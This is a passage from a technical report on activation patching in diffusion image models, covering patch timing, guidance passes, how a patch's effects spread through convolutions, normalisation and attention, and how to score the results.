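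The tensors also differ in how much random noise they carry. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that attention averages over tokens. If each token carries independent noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ × √(Σⱼ weightⱼ²). Equal attention to 1,024 tokens reduces it to σ/32, while attention to a single token leaves it unchanged. The downsampling convolutions in a U-Net can also reduce noise. Lim and colleagues argue that a change in a shallow layer has to adjust image content and noise together, and that deep layers are safer places to intervene. They tested this by suppressing image artefacts, not by copying objects between runs. The argument is still relevant to displaced patches, because a shallow activation moved to a new position brings the noise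 from its old position with it.

In a U-Net, a patch at the bottleneck replaces only part of the state because skip connections still carry the target run's earlier feature maps around it. In a transformer, overwriting the residual stream at the masked positions replaces the whole state there, but the text tokens and the other positions keep information from the target run.

### Two patches that succeed by construction

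Some patches reproduce the source object inside the mask wherever the model holds its information. Let z_j(p) be the latent at position p after j of N steps. A superscript S marks the source run and a prime marks the patched run. If the experimenter overwrites the latent in the mask after every step, including the last, then

z′_N(p) = zˢ_N(p) for every p in M

This is the patching formula applied at the end, where the last overwrite discards whatever the denoiser did in the region. The cat would therefore appear even if a different model had produced the target latent, though pixels near the region's edge may differ slightly from the source because the decoder mixes neighbouring latent cells.

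Overwriting the final layer has the same effect, though less obviously. Common samplers compute the next latent separately at each position:

z_{j+1}(p) = a_j × z_j(p) + b_j × e_j(p)

Here e_j is the denoiser's prediction, and a_j and b_j depend only on the noise schedule. In a typical diffusion transformer, the prediction at p depends only on the final-layer state at p. Suppose a patch copies this full state from the source at every masked position and every step:

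- Both runs start from the same noise, so z′_0(p) = zˢ_0(p).
- If z′_j(p) = zˢ_j(p), the copied state gives e′_j(p) = eˢ_j(p).
- The sampler then combines equal latents with equal predictions, so z′_{j+1}(p) = zˢ_{j+1}(p).

By induction, the region matches the source after the last step. The proof requires the same sampler in both runs and, when guidance is used, a patch in both passes. If the final layer rescales its input according to the prompt, the experimenter must copy the state after that rescaling. A U-Net usually ends with a small convolution. In that case, if the patch comes after the last normalisation, the match is exact starting one position inside the mask's edge.

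Neither result shows that the final layer or the last latent decides what the object is. A patch is informative when it stops early enough for the target prompt to change the region again, when it acts at an earlier layer, or when it copies only part of the state. For example, if the source latent fills the mask for the first 10 of 50 steps and the remaining 40 steps under the prompt "dog" still produce a cat, the early latent largely determined which animal appeared. Stopping at step 49 would show almost nothing, because the last step usually changes little. Effects outside the mask are informative under any schedule because the patch does not directly overwrite that area.

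### One step, a window or every step

Patching an activation at a single step has a limited direct effect because it changes only one prediction. In a flow-matching model with 28 equal steps, that prediction supplies 1/28 of the path from noise to image. Later steps can amplify the change or undo it. Overwriting the latent at a single step has a much stronger effect because it transfers everything the source run has built up in the region by then.

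In the sphere experiment, patching the cross-attention output of block 4 repaired the shape only at the first of the eight steps. Patching the residual stream at that block worked at any of the first six steps, but gave less regular spheres after the first. No patch at that block worked at the last two steps. A late patch could therefore fail because the shape was already settled, even if the copied activation contained all the relevant information.

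A window covers several consecutive steps. *One-Step is Enough* compared windows in a 25-step SDXL run by adding features to chosen regions, such as a tiger texture on a pirate's face. Some windows ran from step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 to the end, and others covered only five steps. Adding the feature throughout changed the image most, and later starts preserved more of the original. Features from one of the up-blocks began to take effect at later steps than features from a down-block. The comparison uses selected images, without success rates for each window.

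Patching every step is the most likely to produce an effect, but the result is the hardest to interpret because the activations copied at later steps already carry the source run's earlier denoising. The 2023 causal tracing experiments patched every step, so they could not show when a layer mattered. It is probably best to begin with all steps, discard the layers that have no effect, and then test shorter windows in the remaining layers. If patching a window of steps has an effect but patching any single step does not, the model may need the information repeatedly.

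Early steps need particular care because many kinds of disturbance change the picture then. When Lim and colleagues scaled up parts of a U-Net during the first 40% of denoising, this mainly changed what the image showed. Scaling the skip connections later mostly sharpened details. If an early patch changes the animal, part of the effect may therefore come from this general sensitivity. The effect of an early patch is also more likely to spread across the image.

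### Sweeping over layers

A sweep repeats the patch for many layers and steps and records the results in a grid. The sphere study needed 19 × 32 × 8 = 4,864 patched generations per random seed, and Plattner and colleagues ran three seeds. For a single-step patch, the experimenter can start from the saved target latent just before the patched step, because the patch doesn't change anything earlier. Over all eight choices of step, this takes 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 denoising steps instead of 64.

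Testing the residual stream first can reduce the number of layers to search. If patches fail up to a certain depth and succeed from there on, as they did at the first step for the sphere, a binary search finds the boundary among 32 blocks in about five runs. The experimenter then needs to test updates only near that boundary. This shortcut can fail if several blocks supply the same information.

Other methods choose candidate layers before patching. *One-Step is Enough* removed the updates of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention transformer blocks one at a time and kept the four blocks whose removal changed the images most. The attention-based ranking of Zarei and colleagues can serve the same purpose. Either method can miss a layer if another layer can take over its role.

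Language model researchers also use attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the difference between source and target activations by the gradient of the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a quick way to find candidates, which researchers then check with exact patches. In a diffusion model, the gradient for an early step must pass through every later step, so the estimate needs more memory and may be less accurate than in a single pass.

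### Which guidance pass to patch

With classifier-free guidance, the experimenter can patch the prompted pass, the unprompted pass or both. If a patch changes the prompted prediction by c and the unprompted one by u, the guided prediction changes by

(1 + g) × c − g × u

With g = 6, adding a change d to the prompted pass alone shifts the combined output by 7d, while adding it to both passes shifts the output by d. Adding d to the prompted pass and subtracting it from the unprompted pass shifts the output by 13d.

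This arithmetic fits a finding from *One-Step is Enough* on the SDXL base model. Adding a tiger-texture feature to both passes left no visible texture, even at twice the strength used in the other tests. Adding it only to the prompted pass worked, and also subtracting it from the unprompted pass worked best. The paper describes the effects in the two passes as inhibiting each other. The formula suggests that the change loses its amplification rather than disappearing, though a real network may respond differently in the two passes.

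When a patch overwrites activations, the prompted and unprompted passes each need activations from the matching pass of the source run. Copying prompted activations into both would make the two predictions more alike and weaken guidance in the patched region. Patching only the unprompted pass changes the result by −g × u, so it can push the image away from the source.

At the first step, the unprompted passes of the two runs are identical because they have the same noise and no prompt, so patching that pass has no effect. At later steps the latents differ, and the unprompted pass also responds to the half-formed cat or dog. Patching only the prompted pass makes sense for testing what the prompt adds, but testing whether the region's whole state is sufficient requires patching both passes.

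The cleanest option is to start without guidance. Plattner and colleagues turned it off because the failure they were studying did not depend on the unprompted pass, and SDXL Turbo runs without it by default. If the claim is about the model's normal use, the experiment still needs to be repeated with guidance.

### Attention inputs or the whole latent

Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had to choose between several of these tensors in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*. Their method edits images in Stable Diffusion 3, its 3.5 versions and FLUX.1 by running a source prompt and an edited prompt side by side. These models use joint attention, so the attention map has four parts: image positions attending to image positions, image positions to text, text to image positions, and text to text.

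Copying the source's whole attention map caused errors because it applied the weights for the source prompt's tokens to the target prompt's text values, and the two prompts may not line up token by token. For example, the T5 text encoder splits "panda" into three tokens but keeps "dragon" as one. Shin and colleagues therefore copied only the queries and keys of the image positions and kept the target's values and text inputs.

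Copying only the image-to-image part of the attention map gave nearly identical pictures, but it required computing the map explicitly, which can make generation up to three times slower. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the map for one attention head has 4,429 × 4,429 scores and takes about 39 MB at two bytes per score, while the head's image queries and keys take about 1 MB.

They copied the queries and keys at all image positions during the first 20% of the steps, so the source largely determined which positions exchanged information, while the target supplied the information itself. In one example, they copied parts of the attention map from a run depicting a dancing bear into a run with an empty prompt. Copying the image-to-image part preserved the layout and geometry, while copying the text-to-text part had almost no effect.

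One of their baselines used the source prompt for the first 20% of the steps and then switched to the edited prompt, which is the same as copying the entire source latent at that point. The table gives the results for FLUX.1-dev on 60 prompt pairs. LPIPS measures perceptual distance from the source image, and CLIPScore measures the match with the edited prompt.

| What the edited run takes from the source | LPIPS | CLIPScore |
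|---|---|---|
| Initial noise only | 0.579 | 0.359 |
| Image queries and keys, first 20% of steps | 0.369 | 0.339 |
| Whole latent after 20% of steps | 0.251 | 0.311 |

Patching the whole latent kept the result closer to the source and further from the new prompt than patching the image queries and keys did. The latent after a fifth of the steps therefore seems to determine more of the picture than they do. Neither patch had a spatial mask, so the comparison cannot show which region was responsible.

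The mask enters through a separate operation, local blending. Shin and colleagues take the attention between the edited words and the image positions from five selected blocks in both runs, apply a threshold, and use the union as the region to edit, E. Once per step, they compute

new latent = E × target + (1 − E) × source

In this report's terms, this is spatially restricted patching of the noisy latent with an inverse mask, because source values overwrite everything except the edited object. The overwriting usually stops halfway through denoising. If it continued to the last step, the background would match the source by construction. Because it stops earlier, a preserved background shows that the remaining steps left it mostly intact.

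Raising the mask threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the edited region on a benchmark of 700 edits, in which FLUX.1-dev started from noise recovered from the original images. Background fidelity rose from 19.92 to 24.79 decibels, while the edited area's match with the prompt fell from 22.56 to 21.61. An experimenter using such a mask for localisation could therefore mistake a change in mask size for a change in the information the latent carries.

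In models that need only four steps, copying queries and keys in every block at just one step could make the output almost identical to the source. Shin and colleagues therefore limited the copying to the first 38 of 57 blocks in FLUX.1-schnell. Colours and rough layout were sometimes hard to edit even in the longer runs, and they attribute this to early steps fixing both. These editing results suggest that image queries and keys can impose one picture's layout on another's content, but they do not locate an object's identity.

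### Memory and random samplers

Saving the image-token states from a whole source run takes about 40 GB for a FLUX image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with 57 blocks and 28 steps. The image has 4,096 tokens with 3,072 numbers each, so the state after one block takes about 25 MB at two bytes per number. If the mask covers only 192 tokens, saving those alone takes about 1.9 GB, but the experimenter then has to repeat the source run to try a mask elsewhere. Guidance doubles these figures if both passes need saving.

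Shin and colleagues run the source and target side by side, which avoids most of the storage because the software can copy each layer's activations immediately. But every patched run then needs its own source run, which roughly doubles the computation in a sweep.

If a sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the patched and unpatched runs also need to use the same noise. Plattner and colleagues reset the random seed before each run and found the same grid of successful patches with DDPM, which adds such noise, as with the deterministic sampler DDIM. Resetting the seed is not enough when a patched run starts from a latent saved partway through, because the random number generator would then supply the first step's noise at a later step. The experimenter has to save the noise for each step, or the generator's state, along with the latent. Some samplers also reuse predictions from earlier steps,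 and a resumed run needs those too. Otherwise, the picture could change even without a patch.

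## How a patched region affects the rest of the image

A patch overwrites activations only inside its mask, but the image often changes outside the mask too. If replacing a dog's activations with a cat's also changes the sofa's fabric, the sofa's appearance may depend on which animal sits on it, or the patch may have disturbed the sofa's activations. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to know which layers can carry a change from one position to another. These layers differ between U-Nets and diffusion transformers, but both architectures can spread a change across the whole image within a single denoising step.

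### Convolutions and changes of resolution

A 3 by 3 convolution computes each output position from the same position and its eight neighbours. A change at one position therefore affects a 3 by 3 square after one convolution, a 5 by 5 square after two, and a square with sides of 2n + 1 after n.

In a 512 by 512 pixel image, one convolution extends the affected area by 8 pixels in every direction on the 64 by 64 grid, and by 64 pixels at the 8 by 8 bottleneck. A change in the middle of the finer grid needs 32 convolutions to reach the furthest edge, but only four at the bottleneck. The table applies these figures to the 192 by 256 pixel object from the earlier example, placed near the middle of the image and aligned with both grids.

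| 3 by 3 convolutions after the patch | Share of positions affected, 64 × 64 grid | Share of positions affected, 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 21.6% | 46.9% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 100% |

A patch on the fine grid also spreads farther by way of the coarse grid, because downsampling passes the change to the bottleneck and upsampling brings it back. One latent position falls within one bottleneck cell. After a single convolution there, the change occupies 3 by 3 cells, which upsampling turns into 24 by 24 latent positions, or 576 of 4,096. The same convolution on the fine grid would have reached nine positions. Skip connections also carry a version of the change that bypasses the bottleneck.

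These figures are outer limits. The influence near the edge may be tiny, since few paths through the network lead there.

Experiments with network design suggest that the size of the input area each output position can draw on affects the whole image. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 face photographs and generated images from the same noise. With the usual three downsampling stages, the network produced new and fairly realistic faces. With two stages, each output position could draw on a smaller area of the input, and the faces were badly distorted. With four, the network mostly reproduced its training images.

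### Normalisation over the whole image

Group normalisation can spread a change to every position at once. The layer divides the channels into groups, computes one mean μ and one standard deviation s per group over all positions, and turns each value x into

(x − μ) / s

before applying a learned scale and shift. Stable Diffusion's U-Net uses it in its convolutional blocks. Because μ and s include the masked positions, a patch alters the normalised values everywhere, even where x itself stayed the same.

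Suppose the mask covers 18.75% of the positions and the patch raises all of a group's values there by 2s. The mean rises by 0.375s. If the region's values had the same mean and spread as the rest before the patch, the variance grows by 0.1875 × 0.8125 × (2s)², which raises the standard deviation from s to about 1.27s. An outside value equal to the old mean was normalized to 0 before the patch and is now normalized to about −0.30. Differences between normalized outside values shrink by about a fifth.

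A patch's effect through group normalisation doesn't weaken with distance, unlike its effect through convolution. If a patch shifts the colour or contrast of the entire background by a similar amount, group normalisation is a plausible cause, although attention could also produce this shift.

Transformers usually have layer normalisation or a close variant, which computes each token's statistics from that token's own channels, so patching one token doesn't change how the others are normalised. This is also true of adaptive layer normalisation, because its scale and shift don't depend on other image tokens.

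### Self-attention

A single self-attention layer can connect any two positions. If a patch changes only the values in the mask, the output at an outside position p changes by

Σ A(p, j) × Δv(j), summed over every j in M

where A(p, j) is the attention weight that p gives to j, and Δv(j) is the change in j's value. If every position attended equally to all the others, a mask over 18.75% of the image would supply 18.75% of each position's output. Patching the residual stream also changes the keys, so the weights themselves shift.

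Attention in real models is less even. In *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) averaged attention weights over all steps and layers of Playground v2.5, a U-Net model, and found that the weight between two positions generally fell as the distance between them grew. *SDiT* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up diffusion transformers, also reports stronger attention between nearby patches, but adds that the attended patches follow the outline of the object. A patch on a cat's head may therefore affect the cat's tail more than it affects a patch of sofa at the same distance.

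A few tokens can have a much wider influence. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), diffusion transformers contain tokens with unusually large activations that attract a disproportionate share of attention. If a mask covers one of these tokens, the patch could change much of the image even if the object at that location has nothing to do with the change. A control mask of equal size would not reveal the problem unless it also covered such a token, so it is worth comparing activation magnitudes in the two masks.

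### Text tokens as a relay

In a U-Net with cross-attention, the text vectors stay fixed, so they cannot carry a change from one region of the image to another. With joint attention, text tokens can pick up information from the patched region in one layer and pass it to image positions elsewhere in the next. Any text token can carry this information, including the template tokens that surround a prompt. The process starts over at every denoising step because the sampler supplies the original text vectors again.

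An estimate of the relay multiplies two attention matrices:

relay = A_IT(ℓ + 1) × A_TI(ℓ)

A_TI(ℓ) contains the attention weights from text queries to image keys in layer ℓ, and A_IT(ℓ + 1) contains the weights from image queries to text keys in the next layer. Suppose the text tokens give 20% of their attention to the patched region, and an image position outside the region then gives 10% of its attention to the text. The weight relayed through the text is 10% × 20% = 2%. This is small for one pair of layers, but a deep transformer has many such pairs.

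Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues (2026), in *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models*, used a similar product of attention weights to study LTX-2, which generates video and sound together. Their prompt described a talking parrot on the shoulder of a silent pirate, but in the video the pirate talked and took on some of the parrot's appearance. The researchers put equal weight on all the parrot's positions, then multiplied the video-to-audio attention of one layer by the audio-to-video attention of the next. The weight moved to the pirate, so the audio tokens linked the two regions.

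A product of attention weights can only suggest a route, though, because it leaves out how large the values are and what the feed-forward layers do with them. Polaczek and colleagues also compared LTX-2 with its video-only variant, and in their paired examples the failures disappeared without audio. This is more direct evidence for the audio route, but the examples are few, and removing a whole branch changes more than one connection.

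### Later steps and the decoder

Common samplers update each position separately, so they don't spread a change themselves. But the changed latent becomes the input to the next step, where the denoiser can spread the change further. Even if the denoiser could spread a change only three positions per step, the change could travel 60 positions in 20 steps, almost the full width of a 64 by 64 latent.

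An experimenter can separate the two stages by comparing the patched and unpatched predictions outside the mask immediately after the patched step. Any difference there spread from the patched region within one pass of the denoiser. The difference in the finished image also includes the effects of all the later steps.

The decoder also spreads the effect of a patch beyond the mask. Each 3 by 3 convolution extends it by 8 image pixels at the resolution of the latent, then by 4, 2 and 1 as the decoder upsamples to full size. Stable Diffusion's decoder also contains group normalisation and a self-attention layer, so a change in one part of the latent can in principle alter any pixel. Comparing the final latents of the patched and unpatched runs outside the mask, before decoding, excludes the decoder's effect. If these latents are identical but the pixels outside the mask differ, the decoder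 caused the difference.

### How far denoisers look in practice

The architecture only limits how far a patch's effects can spread. In an older study, *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) measured the distance that matters in practice. They studied denoisers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, mainly using DDPM++, a U-Net from 2021. For one output pixel, they computed the gradient with respect to every input pixel, which measures how much a tiny change to that input pixel would alter the output. They took absolute values, combined the colour channels and averaged over 1,000 noisy images to get a sensitivity map for each noise level.

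The maps were broader at high noise than at low noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.03, a square of 3 by 3 pixels around the output pixel contained half the total sensitivity. At a standard deviation of 30, the square had to be 13 by 13 pixels to contain half, which is about 17% of the image. At every noise level, most of the sensitivity lay within a square of 15 by 15 pixels.

By this measure, a patch at an early step should spread further within one pass than the same patch at a late step. But gradients measure the effect of very small changes to the input, while a patch replaces whole activation vectors inside the network. The pixel distances also do not apply to latent models, which work on a different grid.

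Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, ask when a denoiser can do without distant information at all. They divide the image into a small region A, a surrounding band B of width r, and the remainder C. The conditional mutual information I(A : C | B) is the amount that C still reveals about A once B is known. If it decays as

I(A : C | B) ≤ γ × e^(−r/ξ)

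for some constant γ and length ξ, a denoiser can restore A from A and a sufficiently wide band B. If ξ grows to the size of the image, the denoiser needs the rest as well. On small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, Hu and colleagues estimated this quantity and also trained denoisers with limited reach. The two methods agreed on a short interval in which local denoising failed. Before and after that interval, nearby information was enough.

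In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues restricted attention in two larger trained transformers, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Each image token could attend only to tokens at most r columns and r rows away, a window of up to (2r + 1)² tokens. DiT-XL used a 16 by 16 grid of tokens and Stable Diffusion 3 used a 32 by 32 grid, with each token covering 16 by 16 pixels.

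The locality gap measures how much the model's prediction changes when its attention is restricted to cut off distant tokens. It is compared with the conditioning gap, which measures how much the prediction changes when the prompt or class label is removed.

Zhang and colleagues set t = 1 at pure noise and t = 0 at the clean image, so sampling runs from 1 down to 0. They describe a window near t = 0.2 as early, although it comes late in sampling. Both gaps were largest near t = 0.2 in DiT-XL and close to t = 1, in the first steps, in Stable Diffusion 3. A prompt for a violin produced two peaks near t = 1 and a weaker one at a later step.

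Zhang and colleagues used a forward-backward test to measure the effect on finished images. They added noise to a clean image up to a level t, denoised it without a label or prompt, and used an image classifier to check whether the class was unchanged. With normal attention, classification errors rose sharply around t = 0.5 in DiT-XL, but only close to t = 1 in Stable Diffusion 3. Restricted attention also produced sharp thresholds, which approached the normal one as r grew. The average pixel error rose smoothly without a threshold, so measuring effects outside the patch by pixels alone could miss a change of object.

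They then switched between normal and restricted attention during sampling. With restricted attention (r = 3) throughout, DiT-XL produced a patchwork of small dogs merged into one another instead of a single golden retriever. Using normal attention between t = 0.7 and t = 0.2, and restricted attention before and after, kept the dog coherent. The reverse schedule did much worse. They also moved a window of normal attention along the run and got the best results when it was centred near t = 0.4.

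The two kinds of test therefore give different results for DiT-XL. Its predictions depend on distant tokens most strongly near t = 0.2, but those tokens help the finished image most around t = 0.4 to 0.5, earlier in sampling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, at late steps, the model carries out long-range computation it no longer needs. In Stable Diffusion 3, distant tokens matter most at the first steps in both kinds of test.

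Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction does not make the model strictly local. Information can move r tokens in each layer, so with r = 3 it can cross DiT-XL's 16-token-wide grid in five layers. In Stable Diffusion 3, attention between image and text tokens stayed unrestricted, so information could still pass between image regions through the text tokens. The restriction also makes each token spread its attention over fewer neighbours, and some of the gap may come from that disturbance rather than from missing information. The switching experiments weaken this objection, because the same restriction did far less harm at some steps than at others.

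Based on these results, a regional patch should affect the rest of the image more when the model relies on distant tokens, which happens in the middle of DiT-XL's run and at the beginning of Stable Diffusion 3's. None of these studies patched a region, so this prediction still needs a direct test.

### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Researchers disagree about why each part of a trained denoiser's output depends mostly on nearby parts of the input. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this to the network's architecture. A denoiser that minimised its training error perfectly could only reproduce training images. Two constraints keep convolutional networks from reaching that optimum. Each output depends on a limited neighbourhood (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount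 (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli built formulas from these constraints, and the formulas' outputs closely matched those of trained convolutional models on four image collections, with a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. In their account, a new image is a mosaic of small patches from different training images.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that locality is a statistical property of the images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be strongly related, so a network of any design can lower its error by using nearby pixels. This would explain why transformers, whose attention has no built-in distance limit, also learn to rely on them. Consistent with this, Niedoba and colleagues found that two U-Nets and two transformers trained on CIFAR-10 departed from the perfect denoiser in similar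 ways.

But the training data are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Levine and Weiss's U-Nets behaved very differently despite being trained on the same images. The results also count against an explanation based only on the size of the network's receptive field. Reducing the number of channels made the faces less sharp, and replacing the zeros at the border with values from the opposite edge made the network insensitive to location, although neither change altered the receptive field. This evidence suggests that the data favour local computation and that the network determines how much of it the model can or must use.

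The network's architecture affects how to interpret a patch that changes nothing outside its region. In a purely convolutional network, a position beyond the reach computed above cannot respond in that pass, whatever the region contains. In a transformer, the absence of an effect is evidence about that particular image and step, and another image might behave differently. For example, two eyes usually match, so patching one could change the other without changing the area between them.

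### Leakage between subjects

Unwanted spread has been studied most in pictures with several similar subjects. In *Be Yourself*, Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) attribute this leakage to attention layers that blend the features of different subjects. They introduce a method called Bounded Attention, which limits the flow of information between subjects during sampling.

He and colleagues measured how strongly subjects attend to one another. They generated an image, outlined its subjects with a segmentation model, then repeated the run from the same seed and recorded the self-attention. In images with two subjects, each position in another subject received an average weight of 0.1168 × 10⁻³, compared with 0.1018 × 10⁻³ for a background position (the paper's running text gives 0.1037 × 10⁻³ for the background). With three subjects, the averages were 0.1360 × 10⁻³ for another subject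 and 0.1001 × 10⁻³ for the background.

Each weight is tiny, but the weights add up over a subject's many positions. At the two-subject average, a subject covering 768 of 4,096 positions would receive about 9% of the other subject's attention. He and colleagues interpret the excess over the background as attraction between subjects. The excess may partly reflect distance, since their measurements show that attention favours nearby positions, and two subjects are often closer to each other than to much of the background.

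Their remedy, isolation attention, removes the other subjects' keys and values when computing self-attention for a given subject in every decoder layer of the U-Net. The table compares it with their baseline, which generates each subject to match a reference portrait. The consistency score measures how well several subjects match their references, and a separate model estimates the aesthetic score.

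| | Consistency, 2 subjects | Aesthetic score, 2 subjects | Consistency, 3 subjects | Aesthetic score, 3 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.559 | 6.61 | 0.238 | 6.77 |
| With isolation | 0.636 | 6.67 | 0.364 | 6.76 |

With three subjects, isolation raised consistency by about half and barely changed the aesthetic score, so the direct connection between subjects seems to contribute to the blending. The subjects could still influence each other indirectly, because they could attend to the background and the background could attend to them. Convolutions and group normalisation also still acted on the whole feature map.

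Stricter blocking can damage the picture. *StoryBooth* (2025), a method for drawing the same characters in several images, first allowed each subject's positions to attend only to one another. This reduced leakage but made the pictures visibly worse in the paper's example images, though the loss was not measured. *StoryBooth* then let each position attend to others at random with a small probability, which remedied the problem. In an ablation of the full method, which also blocks attention between subjects in different images, blocking raised the prompt-match score from 0.612 to 0.706 and character consistency from 0.775 to 0.811.

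The difference in image quality loss may come from how the methods treat the background. He and colleagues kept the connection between subject and background open, while the strict version of StoryBooth cut it, and a subject generated without information from its surroundings may not match their light and edges. The two methods use different models and measures, so this is only a possible explanation. Dahary and colleagues also found that coarse masks at later steps could lower image quality and leave visible seams, so they replaced their boxes with finer masks made by clustering the self-attention maps during generation.

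### Blocking a route as a test

These methods were built to improve pictures, but blocking attention can also show how a patch affects the rest of the image. The usual way to block attention, which Tewel and colleagues also use, is to set the blocked scores to −∞ before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the cat and sofa example, the experimenter would stop all positions outside the mask from attending to those inside it. If the sofa then keeps its fabric, self-attention carried the change to the sofa.

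A single blocked run cannot establish this, because blocking alters the picture even without a patch. When an outside position loses access to a region that had 9% of its attention, the remaining weights grow by about 10%. The test therefore needs four runs, with and without the patch, and with and without the block:

effect through the route = (patched − target) with the route open − (patched − target) with the route blocked

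Here "patched" and "target" stand for any measurement taken outside the mask. The subtraction removes the damage caused by blocking alone, if that damage is about the same with and without the patch. This assumption is hard to defend when blocking badly degrades the image. Restoring some connections at random, as StoryBooth does, would improve the image but leave the blocked route partly open.

A gentler block replaces the information that outside positions receive from the masked region instead of removing it. The experimenter saves the target run's keys and values in that region. In the patched run, positions outside the mask use the saved keys and values, while positions inside it use the patched ones. The sofa positions therefore still receive the dog's information through self-attention, not the cat's. Without a patch, the saved and current activations are the same, so the block changes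 nothing and avoids the loss of quality. The substitution has to continue in every later layer and step, because the cat's information could otherwise reach the rest of the image once the substitution stopped.

The patched region can also affect the rest of the image through the text tokens, and this route has to be blocked separately. Blocking one direction is enough, and the simplest way is to give the text tokens the saved keys and values too. The attention mask in *Uni-Neur2Img* (2025), which fine-tunes FLUX to follow several reference images, illustrates a one-way connection. The text tokens can attend to every group of image tokens, but in the published formula no group of image tokens can attend to the text or to another group. Information can therefore enter the text tokens without passing from them to another image.

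The same substitution works for the other layers. For a convolution, the experimenter computes the outputs outside the mask using the target's saved activations inside it. For group normalisation, the positions outside the mask are normalised with the target's saved mean and standard deviation. In a U-Net, the experimenter also has to resize the mask to each coarser grid and repeat these substitutions there. One cell on a coarse grid can contain both cat and sofa, so some of the spread at the bottleneck can't be blocked cleanly.

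A standard diffusion transformer allows a stricter check because information can travel between image positions in its denoiser by only two routes, direct attention and the relay through the text. If the experimenter blocks both routes from the patched layer onwards at every step, the final latent outside the mask should equal the target's apart from rounding errors. A larger difference points to a mistake in the code or an overlooked route, such as the convolutions in SANA's feed-forward layers. The experimenter can then open one route at a time to see which is sufficient to change the sofa. If either route is sufficient alone, only blocking both will remove the change.

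## Measuring the effect and ruling out false locations

An experimenter judges a patch by comparing the finished source, target and patched images. Effects inside and outside the mask need separate scores, because a single score for the whole image mixes them. If the mask covers 18.75% of the image, a change inside it adds as much to a pixel average as a change about a quarter as strong everywhere outside it.

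### Scoring the masked region

The basic score measures how far the patch moved the region from the target towards the source:

recovery = (m(patched) − m(target)) / (m(source) − m(target))

Here m is any measurement of the region, such as an image classifier's probability that it contains a cat. A score of 0 means that the patch didn't change m, and a score of 1 means that the patch moved m to the source's value. The score can also be below 0 or above 1.

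*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) uses the same formula to study vision-language models, which answer questions about images. If the source and target hardly differ on m, the denominator is close to zero, and random variation can produce a huge score. Song and colleagues keep only pairs in which each run favours its own correct answer and the two runs differ by a minimum margin. For the cat and the dog, this would mean discarding pairs in which the classifier fails to recognise the animals even without a patch.

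An average recovery of 0.5 could mean that half the dogs became complete cats, or that every dog became a hybrid. Song and colleagues also report how often the preferred answer switches, which helps distinguish these cases.

The choice of m determines which changes the score can miss. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, responds to changes in shape and texture but doesn't identify the object. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, blocked the tokens that received the most attention in one layer of Stable Diffusion 3. Across 553 prompts, the resulting images differed from the originals by an average LPIPS distance of 0.189, while their CLIP match with the prompt changed by only about 0.001. A large perceptual distance can therefore come from a different rendering of the same content.

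Image-embedding similarity is better suited to content. An encoder such as CLIP or DINO turns each image into a vector, and the experimenter compares the vectors of two images. But a vector for the whole image contains little information about where the content is. Turri and colleagues multiplied each result's DINO similarity to the source by its similarity to the target. On FLUX.1-schnell, their masked patch scored 20.1 out of 100, while mixing the latents of the two runs in equal parts, with no mask, scored 18.5. A high score therefore doesn't reliably show that a transfer was regional, although the gap was much wider on FLUX.1-dev, at 19.2 against 4.4. Cropping both images to the mask before encoding them gives a more local score.

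An object detector tests more directly whether the region contains a cat. A segmentation model can also outline the animal, and the outline's intersection over union with the mask shows whether the cat is in the right place. Both reduce a hybrid to a single label and may miss a change of material or style. They are also least reliable on strange images, which patches often produce, so it helps to check a sample by eye.

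### Scoring the rest of the image

In a well-matched pair, the two sofas already look alike, so a recovery score for the sofa would have a denominator near zero. The usual measure is instead the distance between the patched image and the target, measured outside the mask. This distance needs a reference, such as the distance that a small change in guidance strength causes.

Wu and Summa provide useful baselines for FID, which measures how far apart two sets of images are. Changing the seed produced an FID of 115, changing the guidance strength by one produced 54 to 58, and switching to another sampling schedule produced 331. Blocking the most-attended tokens produced 432 to 996. The shifts from blocking are roughly four to nine times larger than the shift from changing the seed, although the paper's discussion calls them comparable.

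Averaging the change over the whole area outside the patched region can hide a small but important change, such as a second dog in the corner that grows cat ears. A map of the differences, or a detector run on that area, would reveal it. Comparing the change with both runs helps identify its cause. If the cat casts a different shadow in the source and the patch reproduces that shadow, information about the cat has probably spread. If the sofa changes into something that resembles neither run, the patch has more likely disturbed the computation.

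### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter has 100 matched pairs, with a cat in the source and a dog in the target. A classifier gives "cat" an average probability of 0.90 in the source and 0.10 in the target. The animal covers 192 of 1,024 tokens.

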